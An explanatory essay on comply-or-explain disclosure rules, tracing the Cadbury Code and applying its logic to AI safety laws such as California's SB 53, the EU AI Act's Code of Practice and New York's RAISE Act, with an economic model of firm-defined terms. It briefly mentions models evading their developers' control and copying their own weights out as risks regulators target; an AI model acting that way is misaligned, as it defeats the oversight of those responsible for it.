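# Comply-or-explain disclosure of AI safety practices when the firm defines the key terms

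## What does it mean to let a firm define the key term in its own disclosure?

Disclosure regulation requires organisations to publish information about themselves. Listed companies must publish accounts and a report on how their boards work, and developers of advanced AI models may now have to publish how they test those models for danger. Such rules can require disclosure without regulating the conduct itself. Lawmakers who choose disclosure are betting that readers will react to the report, and that firms will behave better because they expect that reaction.

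The people who can respond to a firm's disclosure vary from rule to rule. Investors can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Journalists and customers can damage the firm's reputation. A regulator can censure or fine a firm that publishes nothing or publishes something false, and under some rules a court can hold a firm to what it wrote. Investors can act on a suspicion, but a regulator or court has to establish a breach, which requires words with a settled meaning.

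Many disclosure rules depend on one word, called the key term. Many also let the reporting firm decide what that word means, which makes it a firm-defined term. For example, a company may declare that its "material" controls work, or an AI developer may declare that its safeguards are "adequate". Both statements may be true in the sense the firm has chosen, but a reader who does not know that sense learns very little from them.

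### Where comply or explain came from

The best-known form of disclosure that gives firms built-in freedom grew out of British company failures. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, which today oversees the UK's governance code), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* traces the committee's creation to the sudden collapses of the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's Polly Peck. Neither company's published accounts had shown any sign of trouble.

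The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), known as the Cadbury Committee, wrote a short Code of Best Practice that companies were free to depart from if they disclosed it. For financial years ending after 30 June 1993, every listed company registered in the UK was to state whether it complied, and to identify and explain any departures. The London Stock Exchange intended to enforce this duty like any other listing obligation, with published censure as one possible penalty. According to *Cadbury report*, a guide from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, the code is widely regarded as the first comply-or-explain governance code.

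The Committee argued against legislation because a statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would then be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could aim at best practice and leave companies some flexibility in how they achieved it, while shareholders pressed those that fell behind. The Committee looked to the big financial institutions for most of that pressure and to the media for some. Companies also faced the threat of legislation, which would probably follow if they did not back the code. The scheme therefore splits enforcement between the exchange, which checks that a statement exists, and investors, who judge whether the reasons in it are good. Nobody is responsible for ruling that a particular departure from the code is wrong.

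The Committee mostly left it to boards to interpret the code's terms. It recommended that a majority of a company's non-executive directors be independent, which it defined as free of any relationship that could materially interfere with their judgement, but each board was to decide whether a given director met that definition. Companies would disclose the directors' relevant interests, so a shareholder could look at the same facts and disagree. Boards were also to write their own rules on which transactions counted as material. Auditors would review the compliance statement, but only for provisions where they could verify compliance objectively, so looser terms got less outside checking.

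The Combined Code replaced Cadbury's in 1998, as Lexisweb's *Codes of Practice* (1992) records, and its current successor is the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024). It has broad principles, which companies must apply, and more specific provisions, which they must follow or explain why they have not. The duty to report comes from the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a company that departed from any provision during the year must name the provision, give its reasons and, if the provision's requirements are continuing, state the period of non-compliance. The same rulebook applies comply-or-explain to climate reporting and to targets for the make-up of boards.

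Investors still decide whether an explanation is adequate. According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), they should expect a plain-language explanation that sets out the background to the departure, a convincing rationale for the alternative, the risks and what the company is doing about them, and whether and when it intends to comply. The FRC even calls a proper explanation evidence of better governance than box-ticking. On this view, a departure is not a failure, and readers should be a little suspicious of a market full of companies claiming perfect compliance.

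### Three designs under one name

The central part of "comply or explain" is a standard written by someone other than the firm, though people often use the term loosely for rules that lack one. Shareholders can read the UK code, so when a company departs from it, they can learn how the company's practice differs from the code.

A rule that only requires a company to describe its own policy does not provide a standard for judging that policy. The FCA, for example, requires a listed company's governance statement to describe the main features of its internal control and risk management systems for financial reporting. This duty does not itself set a minimum level of control, so a company with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately. Readers who want to know whether the controls are weak need a standard from another source.

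The third design makes the firm's own published policy legally binding, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has done since 1 January 2026. The act requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The firm still chooses what the framework says, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. A firm that only has to describe its policy takes little legal risk by making an ambitious promise, but when the policy is binding, the firm could violate any precise sentence in it and so has a reason to word it loosely.

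The companies subject to such laws are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Each law uses its own test to decide what it covers. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies began to publish these voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger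 safeguards or a halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this arrangement as an if-then commitment, in which the developer takes a stated step if the model reaches the level. The developer chooses both the level and the step, and often runs the tests that determine whether the model has reached the level. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with such frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

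### Who fixes the meaning

Each of these designs can be combined with any of three ways of defining the key term, which gives nine combinations. The firm can define the term, a statute or a regulator's binding rule can define it, or the law can go further and prescribe a standardised metric, a quantity that every firm must measure and report by the same method.

| | The firm fixes the term | The law fixes the term | The law prescribes a metric |
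|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply or explain** | Which internal controls are "material" | Which board posts count as "senior" | Share of women on the board, against a 40% target |
| **Describe your own policy or make-up** | What the "main features" of a control system are | Who is a "senior manager" in a headcount by sex | Set tables on the sex and ethnic background of directors and executives |
| **Own policy binds the firm** | An AI developer's capability thresholds | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | Invented case: a parcel carrier must meet its own published target for late deliveries, and the law says how to time them |

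For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the UK code requires boards to declare whether their material controls are effective, and the FRC states that each board determines which controls are material. The FRC reasonably points out that companies differ in size, business model and structure, so a list that suited a bank would suit a mining company badly. But this means two boards can make the same declaration about very different sets of controls.

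The board targets next to it leave companies less room for interpretation. The FCA requires companies to say whether a woman holds at least one of four posts: chair, chief executive, senior independent director or chief financial officer. A company cannot meet this target by classing another post, such as head of marketing, as senior. The 40% figure leaves even less room for interpretation, though the company still picks the reference date within its accounting year. The FCA evidently anticipated that companies might exploit this choice, since it requires them to explain any change of date from the previous year and to note any later change to the board that affects whether they meet the targets.

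The examples in the second and third cells of the middle row fit it only loosely, because they concern a company's make-up and not its policies. They belong there because they set no target to miss. They also show how a definition can change a reported figure. The Companies Act defines a senior manager as an employee responsible for planning, directing or controlling the company or a strategically significant part of it. The governance code defines "senior management" more by rank than by function. The FRC accepts that some companies may therefore publish different figures under the two definitions for the same people in the same year. The set tables reduce such differences but don't eliminate them, because the FCA allows companies to add categories that reflect how they collected the data. It requires them to explain their method.

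A single law can occupy two cells in the bottom row. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds but fixes the harm to which they relate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) summarise the statutory idea as a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage. They propose filling the last cell too, with a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They fear that without a common minimum, a developer with weak or uncheckable triggers will put pressure on the rest to match it.

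The distinctions between the columns are not sharp. Cadbury defined "independent" for firms, but each board still decided who met the definition. "Strategically significant" in the Companies Act leaves a company similar room for judgement. The less clear a legal definition is, the less it limits the firm's discretion, and some definitions limit it very little.

### What would count as success

A disclosure rule can succeed in at least four ways, and people who argue about whether disclosure "works" often have different ones in mind. It can make disclosures comparable, so that readers can see real differences between firms. It can make them accurate. It can let readers predict from the text what a firm will do when the situation it describes arises. It can also change what firms do, which it might do even if hardly anybody reads the reports.

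Compliance statements can be easy to compare and still be wrong. In its reviews of annual reports, the FRC found several companies that had claimed full compliance with the code although they had clearly departed from one or more provisions.

When a firm defines the terms, the opposite failure is more likely, because the firm can easily choose a meaning that makes its statement true. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk concerns what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm to expect from it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Two developers could then report opposite results for equally capable models without either writing anything false.

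A term can help readers predict what a firm will do even when the firm defines it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI had written the threshold and judged for itself that Astra met it, but anyone who had read the framework knew that a finding of "Critical" called for stronger safeguards, and could check whether they appeared. Such predictions hold only while the framework stays the same, and two weeks earlier *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that it was under revision. They also depend on the firm doing what it has said it will do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking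 and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

A disclosure rule can change a company's conduct without giving readers much information, or the reverse. The New York Stock Exchange had required listed companies to have audit committees since 1978, and the Cadbury Committee believed that even those set up mainly to satisfy the requirement had proved their worth. If a British company had created one in 1993 to avoid an awkward explanation, it would have declared compliance in the same words as every other complying company. The rule would have changed the company, but readers would have learned almost nothing about it from the report. When a board explains candidly why its chair is staying beyond the recommended nine years, shareholders learn a good deal, but the chair stays. That outcome is proper under comply or explain, but a legislator who adopted disclosure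 to make dangerous conduct rarer would probably find it unsatisfactory.

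## Which AI safety terms does the law define, and which does it leave to the developer?

The first laws on AI safety disclosure mostly define the harm that worried lawmakers and leave developers to define the precautions. The clearest example is California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk at length but does not define an adequate safeguard.

### What SB 53 defines

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as carried in the AI-law database AGORA, uses two numerical thresholds to define which companies it covers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have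 to publish a safety framework.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" most fully. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from a single incident and meet the minimum of 50 casualties or one billion dollars of damage. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

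The definition excludes some harms that are large enough to qualify. It excludes harm from information that people can get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model (the broad kind of AI model that includes today's chatbots). It also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

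This definition specifies how bad the outcome must be and roughly how it must come about. Although it is the legislature's most careful definition, it leaves developers some room to judge how likely the outcome must be. Two developers might each put the yearly chance of such an incident at one in ten thousand and disagree about whether that risk is material, and the act contains no figure that would show either of them to be wrong.

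### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model weights. Two of the ten largely determine what the framework means in practice.

Thresholds are one term the law leaves to the developer. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute allows several tiers but does not specify how many, set a threshold or prescribe a test.

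The other is adequacy. The developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company. At least on a literal reading, the developer could meet this duty by stating in its framework that a senior committee reviews the test results and approves release once it is satisfied that the safeguards are adequate. That statement describes an approach, but it would fit almost any firm.

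The statute defines the harm precisely, but this does little to narrow a developer's choice of thresholds or safeguards. Two companies could both worry about a biological attack that kills more than 50 people and still disagree completely about how capable a model must be before they withhold it.

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new transparency report, a short public document about a model, when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to count, so readers can look up each company's answer. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework itself has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act neither defines "material modification" nor requires the developer to define it.

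An undefined term can be worse for readers than a firm-defined one, because there may be no published meaning to check, but it leaves the state more room to disagree. If a developer rewrites a threshold and calls the change immaterial, it has decided first what "material" means, but California could contest that decision. If the developer's view prevails, the developer must still keep its current framework on its website, so anyone who compared versions would see the new wording. However, it would not have to explain the change or meet the 30-day deadline.

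SB 53 also gives developers some control over timing. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The public does not see them, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

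### Standardised reporting in the findings and in the duties

One of SB 53's opening legislative findings goes well beyond what the rest of the act requires. In it, the legislature declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required" to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Its reason was that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

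The transparency report is the closest thing to a standard form in the operative text. Every frontier developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The act requires seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Readers can compare most of these easily, but none of them measures how dangerous the model is.

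Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. This is the part that bears on safety, but the act does not standardise it. Developers summarise the assessments that their own frameworks call for, so each summary depends on that company's thresholds and tests, and mismatches such as the one between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds remain. The act encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but does not require it.

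The act partly does what the finding calls for. Every large developer must now write about the same ten subjects, including internal use and weight security, even if it has nothing flattering to report. This standardises the topics, which improves on a voluntary system in which each company chose its own. The reporting is harder to call "objective", since the developer both sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

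Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also allows developers to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A company might well be justified in redacting a threshold that depends on details of weapons production.

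This approach was deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. There is a sensible case for keeping test methods out of the statute, because tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, and a statute that prescribed one in 2025 could have tied developers to a poor measure by 2027. But that doesn't explain why the act provides no other way to arrive at a common method.

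### Comply or explain in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The act defines systemic risk broadly, by a model's reach and its effects on such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and sets no numerical threshold for harm like California's 50 casualties or one billion dollars in damage.

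Following the EU Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

Under paragraph 95 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that does not adhere to the Code of Practice has to tell the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, what measures it has taken. The Commission also expects the provider to explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. The paragraph warns that such providers may receive more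 requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

No other AI safety rule comes as close to comply or explain as the gap analysis, which resembles the explanation a British company gives when it departs from the corporate governance code. The EU's AI Code of Practice recommends, for example, that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release. Suppose a provider that hasn't signed the Code allows them ten. In its gap analysis, it would compare the two figures and argue that ten days are enough, perhaps because it gives evaluators deeper access or more staff. The AI Office could then judge that argument against a standard the provider did not write.

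However, a British company that departs from a provision complies with the rule by explaining itself properly, whereas an AI provider that stays outside the Code must still satisfy Article 55, and a candid explanation of inadequate measures would not be enough. The gap analysis is also only an example of how to explain, and the guidelines that contain it are not binding, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

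The biggest difference is who reads the explanation. Cadbury's committee wanted shareholders to judge it, so companies had to publish it. Under paragraph 95, the provider reports to the AI Office, which can ask follow-up questions and reject a weak explanation, something dispersed shareholders find hard to do. But the provider does not have to publish anything, and the Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives, so customers, researchers and rival developers may never learn that the explanation exists.

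When a provider signs the Code, the Commission will focus on checking whether the provider adheres to it, and may reduce a fine in light of the commitments the provider has carried out. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance. European bodies have yet to develop those standards, and the Code is a temporary substitute. *AI Act: A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI Code Of Practice*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, describes adherence to the Code as giving the same presumption, which the guidelines don't support.

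### Meta outside the Code

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. According to UGGC Avocats, it announced its decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code and the same day the Commission published its guidelines. Kodama and Chen name Meta as an example of a company that must demonstrate compliance by alternative means.

Meta published its own safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, before the final Code came out, so the framework could not compare Meta's measures with the Code. If Meta has since given the AI Office such a gap analysis, the public would see it only if Meta or the Commission released it. The lack of a public gap analysis therefore does not show that Meta has failed to explain itself, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of any explanation it has given.

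Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The duties applied to newer models from release, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks of that date, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), takes these as a sign of what the Office will expect from providers. One set of requests covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is not known whether Meta was among them. Companies that sign the Code can still be questioned. By November,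 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting that the Commission had questioned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents.

### What signatories of the Code still define

The Code settles some questions for its signatories and leaves others partly open. It names four risks that every signatory to its safety and security chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories therefore cannot exclude manipulation, which a developer could do under SB 53 because the statute does not include it among the routes to catastrophe. The Code's cyber category is also wider than SB 53's, since it covers models that help human attackers as well as models that act without oversight.

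Under the Code, the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, within limits. It must set its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory must then justify how it uses them to decide that a risk is acceptable. The measurability requirement, which SB 53 lacks, should at least rule out a tier defined only by a phrase such as "significant uplift", but it does not rule out a measurable tier that is far too high.

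Each signatory also defines its own security goal, which states which attackers it intends to keep away from its models. Kodama and Chen quote the minimum, which is that the goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take into account the model's current and expected capabilities. The model itself can be an insider threat if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The minimum does not name foreign intelligence services, so a signatory has to plan for them only if it counts them among the attackers it expects. Its security measures must be "appropriate" to meet the goal, so a company with a modest goal can satisfy that test with modest security.

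The Code gives a more detailed test for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. Signatories do not have to bring in independent external evaluators for a model that passes. The Code sets these criteria, but the company decides which benchmarks are relevant and which differences matter.

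In places the Code also details what "adequate" covers. Evaluators need adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations and a version with few safeguards, as well as adequate documentation, time, computing power and staff. The Code gives a number only for time, and the twenty business days are a recommendation. Still, a reader who learned that evaluators had four days could compare that with the recommended period, while SB 53 provides no such benchmark.

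The public may not benefit from this extra precision. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can first remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also exempts models that are similarly safe or safer from the duty to publish. California requires companies to publish more but constrains less of what they write. In the EU, much of the detail that could make companies' claims comparable goes to the regulator.

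### New York, Seoul and the White House

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. When she signed the original in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The legislature responded largely by copying California's law, SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new version "closely tracks" SB 53, with a few important differences. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and adhere to it, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and must review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California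 Law*.

Kodama and Chen, who wrote in January 2026 while the amendments were still before the legislature, say that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. More detail helps readers understand one company's threshold but does not make two companies' thresholds comparable. New York's Department of Financial Services could make them comparable, because the amended act gives it broad power to make rules, which it might use to define terms that the statute leaves open. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power, which allows it to accept certain federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting.

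All these laws build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording leaves open who decides what is intolerable. In practice the company has decided, although the commitments called for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments where appropriate. Companies also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. That last promise is stronger than anything SB 53 requires a framework to contain, but it is only as strict as the thresholds, which each company could set for itself.

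The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves even more undefined. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight in detail. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The internal team and the external auditor should assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".

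The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as intended. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of the four layers includes a report to the public.

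### The terms side by side

| Term | Instrument | Who defines it | What the developer must publish about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | The statute, except how likely the harm must be | Summaries of its assessments and their results |
| Capability thresholds | SB 53 | The developer | How it defines and assesses them |
| Adequacy of mitigations | SB 53 | The developer | How it reviews adequacy before deployment or extensive internal use |
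| "Substantially modified" model | SB 53 | The developer | How it decides that a model has changed enough |
| "Material modification" of a framework | SB 53 | Nobody in advance; the developer decides first | The new framework and a justification, within 30 days |
| Framework terms such as thresholds | RAISE Act | Mainly the developer, unless the state makes rules | A framework, in more detail than under SB 53 |
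| "Alternative adequate means" | EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider proposes, the Commission assesses | Nothing; its report goes to the AI Office |
| Risks to assess | EU Code of Practice | The Code names four | A summary of assessment results, where necessary |
| Risk acceptance criteria | EU Code of Practice | The developer, in measurable form | A summary of its framework, where necessary |
| Security goal | EU Code of Practice | The developer, above a minimum | A summary of its framework, where necessary |
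| "Similarly safe or safer" model | EU Code of Practice | The Code, with some judgement by the developer | Nothing; the status can remove the duty to publish a summary |
| "Intolerable" risk | Seoul commitments | The developer, with outside input | By voluntary promise, its thresholds and how it chose them |
| Controls "operating as intended" | White House accord | The developer | Nothing |

Some of these entries may change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which all concern who is covered. The department must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The legislature evidently valued outside checking, but it did not ask for similar recommendations on thresholds or adequacy. The framework section itself appears not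 to have been amended as of May 2026, when the legal database Counsel Stack's copy credited only the original 2025 act.

In the EU, the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Harmonised standards will eventually replace the Code, and their drafters will have to decide how far to let each company set its own acceptance criteria and security goals.

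The American federal government is also working on a statutory definition of "super intelligence". An executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose one. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the existing definition of artificial intelligence. A new definition could change which products fall under federal laws that use the term, but it would not specify what counts as an adequate safeguard.

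## What can a reader learn from a claim whose terms the firm has set?

If a developer decides what "adequate" means, readers have to work out how much they can learn about the risk from that word. Economic theory gives grounds for optimism about disclosure when firms can stay silent but cannot lie. That optimism depends on conditions that may not hold when a firm defines its own terms, even if everything it says is true.

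### Why firms might disclose without being told to

Economists call the optimistic argument unraveling. Milgrom (1981) set out one version in *Good News and Bad News*, in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published another version the same year.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a different risk level from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Readers know this, but they don't know which developer has which level. Each developer has an audited figure of its risk, which it can publish or withhold, and wants readers to think its risk is as low as possible.

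If all ten developers stay silent, a reader's best estimate of each one's risk is the average, 5.5. The five developers with risks from 1 to 5 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers then know that the silent developers lie between 6 and 10, with an average of 8. The developers at 6 and 7 now look worse than they are, so they publish too. The average for the silent group rises to 9, so the developer at 8 publishes, and then to 9.5, so the developer at 9 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and readers can infer that its risk is 10.

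This works only if readers can trust the published figures and are suspicious when a developer publishes nothing. Publishing must also be cheap, because a developer at 5 will not pay much to look slightly better than average.

Readers must also know that each firm has the information. If some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, sellers of poor goods can stay silent and be mistaken for them, a result that *Certification Design with Common Values* credits to a 1985 paper by Dye. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* also finds that unraveling stops when readers are unsure what the sender knows. Suppose each of the ten developers has an even chance of having no reliable test result, and readers can't tell which developers have one. Developers that know their risk is between 7 and 10 will then stay silent, because readers will estimate a silent developer's risk at only about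 6.4. The condition may well fail in AI safety, where tests for dangerous capabilities are immature and a developer can plausibly say that it doesn't know its risk.

A firm-defined term breaks another condition for unraveling, that firms and readers share a scale. In the example, a 3 means the same thing at every developer, and everyone agrees that it is better than a 6. Suppose the developers instead publish the word "adequate", and each defines it for itself. The safest developer gains nothing by using the word, since the most dangerous one can use it just as truthfully. No developer has to stay silent, so readers have no silence to interpret and unraveling never starts.

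In their research survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat standardised assessment as one of disclosure's distinguishing features because it lets buyers compare sellers. They count a seller's own statements as quality disclosure only if someone can independently verify them. If a firm says its safety practices are adequate, but defines "adequate" itself and gives no evidence, its claim would be neither standardised nor independently verifiable.

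### What ten developers can truthfully say

How much a reader learns about the same ten developers depends on who defines the word. Suppose first that a law defines "adequate" as a risk of 4 or less. The four developers with risks from 1 to 4 may use the word, and their average risk is 2.5, compared with 7.5 for the other six. A reader who estimates each developer's risk from its group's average will be wrong by 1.3 points on average. Without this information, a reader who guesses 5.5 for every developer will be wrong by 2.5 points on average.

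Now suppose each developer chooses its own threshold, sets it above its own risk, and does not publish it. All ten then say "adequate", and the reader's estimate of any one developer's risk returns to 5.5.

A developer can help by publishing the highest risk level it counts as "adequate". If that level is 6 and the developer says "adequate", the reader learns that its risk is somewhere from 1 to 6. If developers reported risk on a common metric, the reader would learn the figure itself.

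| What the reader sees | Who can say "adequate" | Reader's best estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.5 for every developer | 2.5 |
| The word, with a legal line at 4 | Risks 1 to 4 | 2.5 with the word, 7.5 without it | 1.3 |
| The word, with private lines | All ten | 5.5 for every developer | 2.5 |
| The word from one developer, with its published line of 6 | That developer | 3.5, if all values up to 6 are equally likely | 1.5 |
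| A common metric | – | The true figure | 0 |

The example assumes that risk is a single number, that each developer knows its own, and that every developer allowed to say "adequate" says it. It also assumes that the metric measures the risk readers care about and that firms do not manipulate it. The figures leave out any change in conduct, although a developer at 5 might well reduce its risk to 4 so that it can say "adequate".

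The most important assumption is that developers are honest. If they lie and nobody checks, all ten will claim to meet the legal line, and readers will learn nothing from the claims. But an inspector who measured a developer at 7 could at least show that its claim was false. If each firm sets its own line, the inspector could measure all ten developers perfectly and find no false statement. Better enforcement therefore makes a term more informative when the law defines it, but not when each firm defines it to suit itself.

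Readers could learn more from published lines than the table suggests. If every developer had to publish its line on the same scale, a developer at 3 could choose a line of 3 to distinguish itself from one at 6. Readers could then assume the worst that each line allowed, and unraveling would start again. But the lines may be on different scales, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds are. A developer at 3 may also choose a line of 6 because it expects its next model to be riskier and does not want to break its own rule.

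*Coarse Grades* shows that when certification is voluntary and costly, the public can learn more from a simple pass or fail than from an exact score. A pass groups a mediocre firm with better ones, which gives it more reason to pay for the test, so more firms take part. The argument is weaker where a law requires every developer to report.

### Statements that nobody can check

Unraveling concerns facts that a firm can prove. Economists call the opposite case "cheap talk", where the speaker can say anything without a direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two cases as ends of a continuum. If a firm defines "adequate" and can stretch the word freely, readers should treat a claim that uses it much like cheap talk, even though the claim looks provable because it appears in a formal document and may be true.

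A claim that readers cannot check can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In the model, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a developer's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. The developer wants the public's estimate to be one point below the truth, perhaps because a bigger gap would cause it trouble later. It can say "low" or "high", and nobody can check. In equilibrium, developers say "low" up to a risk of 7, so the public estimates 3.5 when it hears "low" and 8.5 when it hears "high". A developer at exactly 7 would like an estimate of 6, and both estimates are 2.5 points away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either word. "Low" has widened to cover seven-tenths of the scale, but the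 public can still infer from it that the risk is no higher than 7.

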